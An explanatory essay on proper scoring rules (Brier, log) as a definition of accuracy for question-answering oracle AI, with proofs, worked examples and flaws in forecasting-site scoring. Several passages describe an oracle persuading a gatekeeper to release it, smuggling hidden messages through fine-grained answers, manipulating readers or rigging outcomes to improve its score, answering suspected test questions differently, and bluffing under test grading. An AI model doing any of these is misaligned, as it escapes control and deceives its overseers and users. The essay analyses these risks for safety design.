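# Proper scoring rules as a specification of accuracy for oracle AI

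## Oracle AI and the problem of defining an accurate answer

An oracle AI is an AI system that its builders restrict to answering questions, so it does not operate machinery or carry out plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on an internet forum about rationality and AI. Whoever builds such a system has to define a good answer, first to train the system and later to check it. For answers stated as probabilities, a well-developed candidate is the proper scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. A forecaster expects the best grade from it by stating the probability it actually holds. Such a formula covers part of what people mean by an accurate answer, and how much it covers depends on decisions the builders still have to make.

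### Why build an oracle

AI safety researchers first discussed oracles as an alternative to agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compares an oracle with a "genie", which tries to achieve its owner's wishes, and with a "sovereign" AI, which acts on goals of its own. A genie or sovereign with flawed goals acts on them directly, whereas a person who reads an oracle's wrong answer can still decline to act on it. Researchers continue to work on the idea under newer names. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) links it to "Scientist AI", a research programme for systems that predict and never act. The hope is that a system that only reports its beliefs cannot acquire the drive to reshape the world that makes goal-directed agents dangerous.

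Armstrong thinks an oracle is safer than an agent but still not very safe. An oracle could use text alone for what he calls social engineering, and he cites informal games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, played a confined AI and tried to persuade a gatekeeper to release him. Yudkowsky got out in three of five games, even though the gatekeeper stood to earn $10 by refusing. Five games with small stakes are weak evidence of how often such persuasion would work, but they show that it can. Armstrong also worries that people might come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody would dare switch it off. However, he notes that a well-designed box prevents physical escape and that builders can add further checks.

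Bostrom is more cautious about the ranking. In *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15* summarises, he notes that an owner can misuse an oracle that works as intended, and that oracles, genies and sovereigns can more or less emulate one another.

Yudkowsky's objection in *Dreams of Friendliness* bears more directly on accuracy. He argues that an oracle needs goals in order to decide how to think, although its proponents often suppose that it needs none because it just answers questions. It has to plan what information to acquire and pick one answer from all possible responses, nearly all of which are useless. Someone who tells a stranger the time does not notice wanting anything, but the reply depends on purposeful machinery, including a watch and a trained brain. "Goal" may be the wrong word for what goes on inside a trained predictor, but something still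 has to select the answer, so somebody has to define which answers count as good.

### Informative accuracy

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) find strict truth unsuitable as the definition of an accurate answer. An oracle asked about an election could give an error-free list of atoms that leaves the reader with no idea who won. The three authors instead want "informative accuracy", meaning that the answer should be true and should tell the person what they were trying to find out.

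Limiting the oracle to one-word answers does not help much. If it can say "yes", "no" or "undetermined" and must be strictly right, it can answer "undetermined" to nearly everything and never make a mistake, because very little about the future is certain. If it can say only "yes" or "no", the answer misleads. "Yes, the mayor will win" covers both a 51% chance and a 99% chance, which a campaign manager would treat very differently.

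The paper describes the required accuracy metric as AI-complete, meaning that nobody could build it without solving general AI. The metric would have to rank true answers by how informative they are to the person who asked, which depends on what that person meant by the question, what they already believe and how they will read a given sentence. A program that could do all this would understand people about as well as the oracle it has to grade. The builders would therefore need something close to a general AI before they could define the target for training one.

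They find a stated probability for an event with two outcomes more promising. An answer of "70%" commits the oracle to something, which "undetermined" does not, and it distinguishes between the two mayors whom "yes" lumps together. The grader doesn't need to understand language or the reader, only to know the stated number and whether the event happened. However, this limits what people can ask. They have to break their problem into events with two outcomes first, and much of the judgement about what is informative shifts to choosing those events.

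Answering with a probability also lets an oracle pass more information out of its box. Armstrong recommends limiting an oracle's output, because every additional possible answer gives it more room to pass a hidden message. His example of a riskier format is the first three significant figures of a probability, compared with "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The first format carries roughly 10 bits per answer and the second roughly 1.6. He grants that the finer answer may save some follow-up questions. An oracle that answers with probabilities can also still influence people through what it predicts. LessWrong lists this danger for "predictors", systems that take in a body of data and return a probability distribution over future data.

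*Oracle AI: Human beliefs vs human values*, a short forum post by Armstrong, proposes a quite different definition, in which the oracle maximises the accuracy of human beliefs on a question while keeping human values fixed or nearly fixed. This would rule out the list of atoms, since a list nobody can read would not improve anyone's beliefs. But the grade would then depend on the state of a human mind, which gives the oracle an incentive to influence that mind in any way that raises the grade. The proposal also needs a clear distinction between beliefs and values. Armstrong suspected that this distinction would be hard to draw because it would make a safe oracle possible.

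### Would opposed groups agree on the definition?

Armstrong argues that defining accuracy, even if it is hard, is much easier than defining good values. He lists groups with opposed aims, including libertarians, communists, Kantians, religious groups and neo-Nazis. To build an autonomous AI it regarded as safe, each group would have to imprint most of its own values on the system, so the results would differ from group to group. But all of them would mean the same thing by a safe oracle, an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. For that purpose, he writes, "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant". He supports the claim with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, as a rough measure that he does not mean to be taken too literally. Each group's values require a long description that a safe oracle does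 not need, so he concludes that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle.

The argument depends on "accurately" having a short description, and the 2012 paper gives good reason to think it does not. A metric for informative accuracy has to contain a model of what people find informative, and that model would not be a short program. The argument is much stronger for probabilities of two-outcome events, where the grading formula fits on one line and is politically neutral. A libertarian and a communist could both accept the formula while disagreeing about what to put into it.

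People who share a standard of accuracy would still differ over which questions to ask. Journalistic fact-checking gives some idea of how much. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared two American outlets, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, and found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both. Part of the reason is that PolitiFact published far more articles. *Matching claims appendix for "'Fact checking' fact checkers"* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives Lim's sample as 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the Post, all on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Even if every Post article had matched a different PolitiFact article, nearly three-quarters of PolitiFact's would have had no match. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) looked at false and misleading statements by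 Donald Trump as president and found that the Post had covered 77.4% of PolitiFact's checks. The two figures are calculated on different bases, but the large difference between them suggests that selection depends heavily on whom the outlets are covering and how many articles they publish. Groups that want different futures have more reason to ask different questions than two newsrooms doing the same kind of work.

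An oracle's answers can also be of little use even when everyone agrees on their accuracy. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, mentions a machine that reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. Builders might be able to make such a machine safe, and no faction could dispute its reports, but according to the entry, nobody can see how to use it to save the world.

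Simplification is another source of dispute. Fact-checkers reduce a long finding to a rating, such as a mark on PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter, and Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, called this "an editorial, not a scientific, method". In an earlier version of Lim's study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), the ratings of claims that both outlets had checked had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Lim called that much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. Her published version is milder and finds that the two outlets did fairly well on clear-cut cases. The disagreement is presumably concentrated in the middle of the scale, where fact-checkers have to decide how much a missing qualification matters. An oracle that answers in sentences would make that sort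 of decision every time, and two groups could accept all the facts behind an answer and still call the summary slanted.

Even when people agree on a question and the oracle answers it clearly, they can still disagree about who should hear the answer. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model an AI oracle that advises a defender and an attacker in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In one example, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player picks one to search. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0; in every other case each gets 1/2. Without advice, both players average 1/2. If the oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, she averages 3/4, because she always searches the right place and the attacker does so half the time. If it tells both players, each averages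 1/2 again.

Mattsson and colleagues prove a more general result about almost all games of this kind in which the players know the payoffs but lack the computing power to work out their best strategies. Public advice that always lets the defender compute her best strategy also lets the attacker compute his, provided that he can solve every problem she can, as well as systems of linear equations. In certain other games, the AI can help the defender alone by revealing only part of what it knows. So two enemies could agree on whether an oracle's answer was accurate but disagree about whether it should give the answer, to whom, and how much of it. Mattsson and colleagues chose games of pure conflict because they can define "helpful" and "harmful" precisely in them. Most real disputes leave more room for answers that both sides would welcome.

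I think a narrower version of Armstrong's claim survives all this.

People can accept the same score whatever their aims, once they have agreed on the question, the form of the answer and how to decide the result.

### What a full specification contains

Suppose a forecaster, human or AI, is asked "Will the sitting mayor win the election on 4 May?" The probability it holds that she will win is its belief, *q*, and the probability it states is its report, *p*. These can differ, as when a forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.9. A scoring rule is a function that assigns the report a number once the outcome is known, with higher numbers being better here. The Brier score is minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with a win coded as 1 and a loss as 0. A report of 0.7 therefore scores −(0.3)² = −0.09 if the mayor wins and −(0.7)² = −0.49 if she loses. The Brier score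 is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster maximises its expected score only by reporting its belief, as long as the report cannot affect the outcome. One oracle design tries to meet this condition by hiding the answer from everybody.

Resolution is the official decision on how the question came out, and the resolver is the person, rule or program that makes it. The resolution can differ from what happened. Suppose the mayor leads by four votes on election night, loses the recount and wins in court in August. The forecaster's score depends on the resolver's decision, which will be a loss if the resolver closed the question in May.

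To define accuracy for an oracle that reports probabilities, its builders have to fix five things:

1. The question. "Win" needs a definition if there may be a run-off, and the wording has to cover a postponed election. Somebody also has to decide that this question is worth asking.
2. The possible answers. The oracle might report any number from 0 to 1, or only whole percentages, or only steps of ten points. The builders also have to decide whether it may decline to answer, which would bring "undetermined" back.
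3. The resolver. For the mayor this could be the town's election office. Where no event will ever settle the matter, people have to work out the answer themselves, and Armstrong suggests a way to do that by sampling. Give the oracle only questions that people could solve with enough time, pick perhaps a thousand of its answers at random and check those exhaustively. The picking has to come after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could deduce which questions faced a test might answer those differently.
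4. The scoring rule. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper too, but it treats confident mistakes much more harshly. If the oracle reports 0.01 and the mayor wins, the Brier score is −0.98 and the log score is −4.6. For a report of 0 they are −1 and minus infinity.
5. How scores combine. The builders can add scores up or average them, and can weight some questions more than others. They also have to say what a skipped question earns. No Brier score is above zero, so if they add up the scores and count a skipped question as zero, an oracle that answers nothing gets the best possible total. Entering a report of 0.5 for each skipped question, at a cost of −0.25, removes that reward for silence.

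## How the log and Brier scores reward honest probabilities

Of everything the builders have to fix, the scoring rule has the best-developed theory behind it. For a report *p* and an outcome *y*, coded 1 or 0 as before, the two standard rules are:

- Brier score: S(p, y) = −(p − y)²
- Log score: S(p, y) = ln p if y = 1, and ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Both are strictly proper. The proofs are short, and they also give the exact cost of a dishonest report.

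### The two proofs

A forecaster with belief *q* expects a Brier penalty of (1 − p)² with probability *q* and a penalty of p² with probability 1 − q. Its expected score is therefore

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Both sides multiply out to −q + 2pq − p². The term −q(1 − q) is the expected penalty due to uncertainty about the outcome. It does not contain *p*, so the report cannot change it. The term −(p − q)² is zero when the report equals the belief and negative otherwise, so the expected score is highest only when p = q.

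A forecaster who believes the mayor has a 0.7 chance of winning might consider reporting 0.9. If the mayor wins, the exaggeration improves the Brier score from −0.09 to −0.01. If she loses, it worsens the score from −0.49 to −0.81. Weighted by the forecaster's own belief, the expected score is −0.25 for the exaggerated report and −0.21 for the honest one. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7.

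The expected log score splits in the same way:

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = −H(q) − D(q, p)

Here H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty that is largest at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 0 and q = 1. The other term, D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, a measure of how far the report is from the belief.

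It remains to show that D is positive unless p = q. The natural logarithm satisfies ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to x = p/q and to x = (1 − p)/(1 − q) gives

−D(q, p) ≤ q(p/q − 1) + (1 − q)((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1) = (p − q) + (q − p) = 0

with equality only when p = q. (If the forecaster is certain, only one of the two logarithms counts, and a report of 0 or 1 obviously maximises it.) For a belief of 0.7, honesty has an expected log score of −0.611 and a report of 0.9 has −0.765.

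### Rules that do not work

A rule can give a higher score for a higher probability on the actual outcome and still reward dishonest reports. Suppose the oracle's score is the probability it gave to the outcome, so that it scores *p* if the mayor wins and 1 − *p* if she loses. If the oracle believes she will win with probability *q*, its expected score is (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*, a straight line in *p*. When *q* is 0.7, the honest report scores 0.58 on average, a report of 0.9 scores 0.66 and a report of 1 scores 0.70. Any forecaster who thinks the event more likely than not gets the highest expected score by claiming to be certain of it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". An oracle that maximised it would be back to answering "yes" or "no", and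 would give the same report for a mayor with a 51% chance of winning as for one with a 99% chance.

The zero-one score has a weaker failure. It gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an outcome has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 from any report above 0.5. The honest report is among the best, so the rule is proper, but 0.51 and 0.99 do equally well, so it is not strictly proper and gives the forecaster no incentive to report exactly 0.7.

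### The general form

Every rule of the following form is strictly proper, provided that *G* is a strictly convex function:

S(p, y) = G(p) + G′(p)(y − p)

Strictly convex means that the graph of *G* curves upwards everywhere, so a tangent line touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else. G′(p) is the slope of the graph at *p*.

The proof is geometric. A forecaster with belief *q* expects *y* to be *q* on average, so its expected score for reporting *p* is G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). This is the height at *q* of the tangent line to the graph of G at *p*. If the forecaster reports p = q, the line touches the graph at *q*, and the expected score is G(q). If it reports anything else, the line is below the graph at *q*, and the gap between them is the expected score it loses by misreporting.

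For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), with slope 2p − 1. At 0.9 the graph has height −0.09 and slope 0.8. Following the tangent back to 0.7 gives −0.09 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.25, the same figure as before. For the log score, *G* is minus the entropy. (*G* also fixes how much a forecaster gains from more evidence.)

Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex *G*, apart from some rules that give infinite scores. Where the graph has a corner, the line can have any slope that keeps it below the graph.

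There are infinitely many strictly proper rules because there are infinitely many curves of this kind. For example, the arbitrary choice G(p) = p⁴ gives a score of 4p³ − 3p⁴ if the event happens and −3p⁴ if it does not. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report then has an expected score of 0.240, and a report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.073. The linear score can also be made strictly proper by dividing it by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The result is the spherical score, under which the same two reports have expected scores of 0.762 and 0.729.

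Multiplying all of a rule's scores by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which report is best (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Builders can therefore add 1 to the Brier score to make it positive.

Dividing a proper score by something that depends on the outcome can make it improper. Meteorologists often publish "skill scores", which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper, even when based on a proper score. Suppose the reference forecast for rain is 0.2 and the forecaster believes 0.7. On a single forecast, the skill score divides the forecaster's Brier penalty by the reference's penalty, which is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. An error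 on a dry day therefore counts sixteen times as much as the same error on a rainy day, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.13 instead of 0.7. The problem fades when the scorer averages over many independent forecasts before dividing, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 for the Brier skill score. It is still a good reason to check the whole grading procedure and not just the scoring formula.

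### From weather forecasts to a general theorem

The Brier score came out of a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading systems led forecasters to start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than what the weather would be. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, gives an example from Brier's later work with a colleague. If a forecaster must state tomorrow's temperature as one number, the best number depends on the grading: the most probable temperature if the grader counts exact hits, the median if the grader averages the absolute errors, and the mean if the grader uses squared errors.

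Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and grade them with squared errors. His score adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it is twice the penalty used here and runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. He worked through ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 (−0.095 and −0.21 in the units used here). Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". Some colleagues criticised the score at first, which he attributed partly to disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast rain with confidence.

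Brier's formal argument showed that a forecaster who must give the same probability on every occasion scores best by stating how often the event actually happens. Norton describes how a separate literature then used the same algebra with the forecaster's belief in place of the frequency, as in the proofs above. The belief version shows that a strictly proper rule gives an oracle a reason to report what it thinks. The frequency version shows that the rule also gives it a reason to be well informed, because an oracle with wrong beliefs will score worse however sincere it is.

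The log score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, reprinted as Good (1992), he proposed a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. In 1956 John McCarthy gave what Waghmare and Ziegel regard as the first clear statement of the property now called propriety, and characterised all the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had put the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*.

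Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) extended McCarthy's result using convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. In the same year, the statistician Leonard Savage used proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and the formula with *G* is often named after him. In *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, the journal version of their earlier report, Gneiting and Raftery (2007) gave the theorem for general sets of outcomes, including continuous quantities such as a temperature or a vote share.

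Both original rules are still in use. Waghmare and Ziegel mention that the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus grade with the Brier score and the log score respectively. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

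### Two proper rules can disagree about who is better

Every strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but the builders' choice of rule still matters because real forecasters make mistakes and the rules penalize those mistakes differently.

Suppose two forecasters each predict the same ten events, and nine of the events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a probability of 0.999, and forecaster B gives every event 0.65. The table also includes a third forecaster, who always gives 0.9.

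| Report on all ten events | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.999 | −0.100 | −0.692 |
| B: 0.65 | −0.153 | −0.493 |
| 0.9 | −0.090 | −0.325 |

The forecaster who says 0.9 comes first under both rules, as the theory requires. But the rules rank A and B differently, with A ahead on the Brier score and B ahead on the log score. Almost all of A's bad log score comes from the one event that did not happen, which added ln 0.001, or −6.9. The Brier penalty for the same mistake cannot exceed 1.

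More data would not settle the argument, because the averages would stay the same if nine-tenths of such events kept happening. Waghmare and Ziegel say that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. They conclude that anyone comparing forecasters has to choose the rule with the application in mind.

One way to make that choice is to consider who will use the forecasts. Suppose each reader has a threshold *c* and acts only if the reported probability is above it. A reader who needs to be nearly certain before signing a contract has a threshold close to 1. Each reader loses *c* by acting when the event does not happen, and 1 − *c* by failing to act when it does. With these losses, acting makes sense exactly when the true probability is above *c*. Adding up the losses of all readers, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to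 1, gives the Brier penalty up to a constant factor. The log penalty comes from the same sum with each threshold weighted by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a reader with a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery trace this view of scoring rules to a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish.

This explains the table. A misleads readers with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.999 into acting when they should not, while B misleads readers with thresholds between 0.65 and 0.9 into holding back when they should act. B misleads readers across a wider range of thresholds, but the log score gives most weight to the readers A misleads. The log score therefore looks like the better choice if people will rely on an oracle for decisions that demand near-certainty, and the Brier score looks better if one wildly confident mistake should not outweigh nine good forecasts.

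The log and Brier scores also differ when there are three or more possible outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both gave the winning candidate 0.6, but one split the rest evenly between two losers and the other put all of it on one of them. The log score treats the forecasters alike because it uses only the probability given to what happened. The Brier score, summed over all three candidates as in Brier's original, is −0.24 for the even split and −0.32 for the other. It is not obvious that the second forecaster deserves a worse score, and statisticians have argued about it.

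The choice of rule can affect training as well as grading. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that proper rules all have the same ideal solution but train a model differently when data are limited. In an extreme case, a system that could learn only to assign a probability of 0.999 or 0.65 to each of the ten events would learn to assign 0.999 under the Brier score and 0.65 under the log score.

### Why this makes accuracy comparatively easy to specify

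These disagreements are minor compared with the difficulty of grading answers in ordinary language. Grading those answers requires a model of the person asking, whereas the Brier and log scores can be computed from only a stated probability and a resolved outcome.

The log and Brier scores do not depend on whether the reader approves of the answer. If builders trained an oracle on people's ratings of its answers, an answer could earn a high rating by sounding convincing or by telling people what they already believed, neither of which would improve its Brier score. A forecast of 0.7 gets a Brier score of −0.09 if the event happens, whether or not readers like it. This is a large part of the appeal of proper scoring rules as an objective for oracle AI, a use that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest.

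### The assumptions in the proof

The result assumes that the forecaster maximises its expected score, that neither the forecaster nor its report can affect the outcome, that the question is resolved correctly, and that the question is given.

Maximising the expected score is a stronger condition than wanting a good score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, describes it as an implicit assumption that forecasters are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average score and not how widely scores vary. A cautious forecaster may instead minimise the expected *square* of its Brier penalty, which gives large losses disproportionate weight. With a belief of 0.7, it should then report about 0.57. Moving the report towards 0.5 raises its expected Brier penalty but lowers the largest penalty it could receive.

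The forecaster also has to have a belief for the report to match. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume this about the AI models they analyse. Norton shows what happens when a person's degrees of belief are not probabilities. Someone who gives the mayor 0.7 to win and 0.5 to lose, which adds up to 1.2, gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58, for a win instead of the 0.7 they believe. Norton calls this rewarding people for lying about their beliefs. A builder might not mind, since the reported probabilities at least add up to 1.

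The proofs also assume that *q* stays fixed as *p* varies. That is reasonable for tomorrow's rain, which the forecast doesn't affect. But if voters stay home because of an election forecast, changing *p* changes *q*, and the best-scoring report may no longer be honest. A forecaster that could rig the election could improve its score even more simply, by making the result match its forecast.

Incorrect resolution changes which report the scores reward. Suppose the resolver records the wrong winner 10% of the time, whoever wins the election. A forecaster who gives the mayor a 0.7 chance of winning should expect the resolver to record a win with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so reporting 0.66 maximises its expected score. This is its honest probability that the resolver will record a win, but people wanted its probability that the mayor will win.

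Finally, the proofs assume that the question has already been chosen, and neither formula adjusts for its importance or difficulty. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.0099 when its belief is 0.99, but −0.25 on a fair coin toss, however skilled it is. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters have answered exactly the same questions.

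## Forecasting contests: which questions get answered

Strict propriety applies to one question at a time. Oracles and people who compete on public forecasting sites face many questions, and someone has to combine their scores into a total or an average. A forecaster that states its belief on every question it answers can still improve its combined score by choosing which questions to answer.

### What silence should earn

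Suppose an oracle gives one event a probability of 0.95 and another 0.6. Its expected Brier scores for honest answers are −0.0475 and −0.24. If the builders average its scores over the questions it answers, its expected score is −0.144 for answering both and −0.048 for skipping the second. If they add up the scores and count a skipped question as 0, its expected score is −0.288 for answering both and 0 for answering neither. In either case, the oracle scores better by skipping the second question, so the builders lose that forecast even if 0.6 was the best estimate anyone could have made.

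If 0.25 is added to the score of each answered question, the oracle can no longer raise its total by skipping either one. The two answers then have expected scores of 0.2025 and 0.01, both higher than the zero it gets for skipping a question. Skipping the second question still raises its average, because answering both averages 0.106 and answering only the first averages 0.2025. Builders who prefer an average have to divide by the number of questions they asked, not the number the oracle answered.

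Builders may also want an oracle to decline questions when it is unsure. They can encourage this by giving it a fixed score *a* for each question it skips. If the oracle believes the probability is *q* and reports it honestly, its expected score is G(q), so it does best to skip the question whenever G(q) is below *a*. Under the Brier and log scores, this happens when *q* lies between 1 − *c* and *c*, where *c* is the confidence at which G(c) = *a*. For the Brier score, *a* = −c(1 − c).

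| Confidence *c* needed to answer, for or against | Brier payment for silence | Log payment for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (answers everything) | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.673 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.500 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.325 |
| 1 (answers only if certain) | 0 | 0 |

The score *a* for abstaining gives the oracle no reason to misreport when it does answer. Its best expected score is now the larger of G(q) and *a*, which is still a convex function but has a flat stretch in the middle. When the oracle abstains, readers can infer only that its belief lies somewhere in that stretch.

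Averaging over answered questions also gives skipped questions an implicit penalty equal to the forecaster's own average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone with an average Brier penalty of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they know that probability exactly. A report between 0.4 and 0.6 would worsen their average whatever happened, because even the smaller of the two possible penalties is above 0.16.

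Many forecasting sites compare forecasters with a baseline. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a baseline score, which compares a forecast on a yes-or-no question with a forecast of 50%, and a peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Metaculus designed the baseline score for people who like to answer every question. The peer score compensates for how difficult each question is.

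If the baseline forecast is *r* and the forecaster believes *q*, the forecaster's expected lead under the Brier score is (q − r)². This is never negative, so a forecaster scored on its total lead has no reason to skip a question, and on some sites even copying the crowd earns points. If the score is the average lead, forecasters again have a reason to skip questions. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and a forecaster knows it will not happen. Reporting 0 gains a lead of only 0.0025, which lowers the forecaster's average if it is usually higher than that. Sempere and Lawsen suggest entering the crowd's median for every unanswered question and then averaging over all questions.

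ForecastBench is a public benchmark for AI forecasters. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines its main score as 1 minus the square root of the average Brier penalty, so always answering 50% earns a score of 50%. The square root has to be taken after averaging, because taking it for each question would give 1 − |p − y|, where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, and this linear score is improper.

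### No credit for "I don't know"

Many tests of language models do not ask for probabilities. They give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading rewards bluffing. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess has an expected score of 0.1 and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess every time. In the terms used above, an answer is worth *q* and abstaining is worth 0, so the confidence needed to answer is zero.

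*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists some of the best-known tests as using such grading, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. The one exception it mentions is WildBench, where a grader rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under WildBench's rubric, "I don't know" can still score below a fair answer with minor errors.

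Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each test should state a confidence target *t*, and that models should answer only when their confidence is above it. One grading scheme that rewards this gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with probability *q* of being right scores q − 3(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.75. They want these targets added to established tests such as SWE-bench. Most earlier work put penalties for errors into specialised tests of hallucination, so other tests still reward guessing.

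A confidence target still reveals much less about a model's confidence than a proper score does. The model gives the same answer at 76% confidence as at 99%, so a reader who needs 95% before acting cannot tell whether the answer meets that threshold. The scheme suits tasks where the answer is a name or a piece of code and the tester knows roughly how serious mistakes are.

*I-CALM* (2026) points out that much of the research on abstention concerns questions that are underspecified or have no answer. Declining such questions is correct. Declining a clear question, such as one about the mayor's chances, is different, and an oracle's builders have to decide whether they want it to do that.

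### An improper rule at Good Judgment Open

Questions on forecasting sites can stay open for a year or more, and forecasters update their forecasts during that time, so the site has to combine many forecasts on the same question. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, which grew out of a large research project on forecasting, combined them improperly.

The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier penalties and multiplied the result by the participation rate, the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. This rule was flawed because the weight of early forecasts depended on when the question resolved. If a question due to run for 52 weeks resolved after two, forecasts from those two weeks counted as full participation and carried the question's whole weight, but they carried only 2/52 of it if the question ran for the full year.

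Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now and otherwise will not happen, in which case the question stays open for the year. A forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and 0 after that. Its expected penalty is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is smallest at p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 0.74. Someone who believes 10% should therefore report 74%, because a high report that turns out wrong gets diluted over the year and a low one that turns out wrong does not. The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the same calculation gives a best report of about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1 where the formula needs 0.01.)

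Dividing by the question's scheduled length, even when it resolves early, fixes this. Both terms are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best report is 10% again.

Sempere and Lawsen also looked at a real question on the site, whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. They judged the crowd's early forecasts far too high but doubted that anyone had inflated them on purpose. One question is weak evidence, though forecasters who drift towards whatever earns points would produce that pattern without noticing. When they contacted the company behind the site, it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during an earlier government-funded tournament, where the other participants voted against fixing it. The company's professional forecasters use a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

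Metaculus correctly scores questions that can resolve early by averaging over their scheduled lifetime, with a score of 0 for each day after an early resolution. Users who were right therefore sometimes wonder why they earned so little. Metaculus explains that each day works like a separate question whose weight must be fixed in advance.

It is less clear whether the old incentive survives at Good Judgment Open. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, the site still multiplies a forecaster's lead over the crowd by the participation rate, which is the percentage of "possible days" with an active forecast. The incentive depends on whether the possible days end when a question resolves early, and the definition doesn't specify this. Forecasters score 0 on questions they skip, and they cannot withdraw once they have answered. RAND has closed its own forecasting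 site, which the same software company, Cultivate Labs, had built. The site's archive ranks forecasters by their Brier scores relative to the crowd, and under RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* they could skip questions they felt unable to judge.

### Prizes for the top places

A proper rule can also stop rewarding honest forecasts when organisers base prizes on scores. Suppose ten people forecast one toss of a fair coin and the best score wins, with ties broken at random. If everyone reports a 0.5 probability of heads, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one player reports 1 instead, that player wins half the time, although their expected Brier score falls from −0.25 to −0.5.

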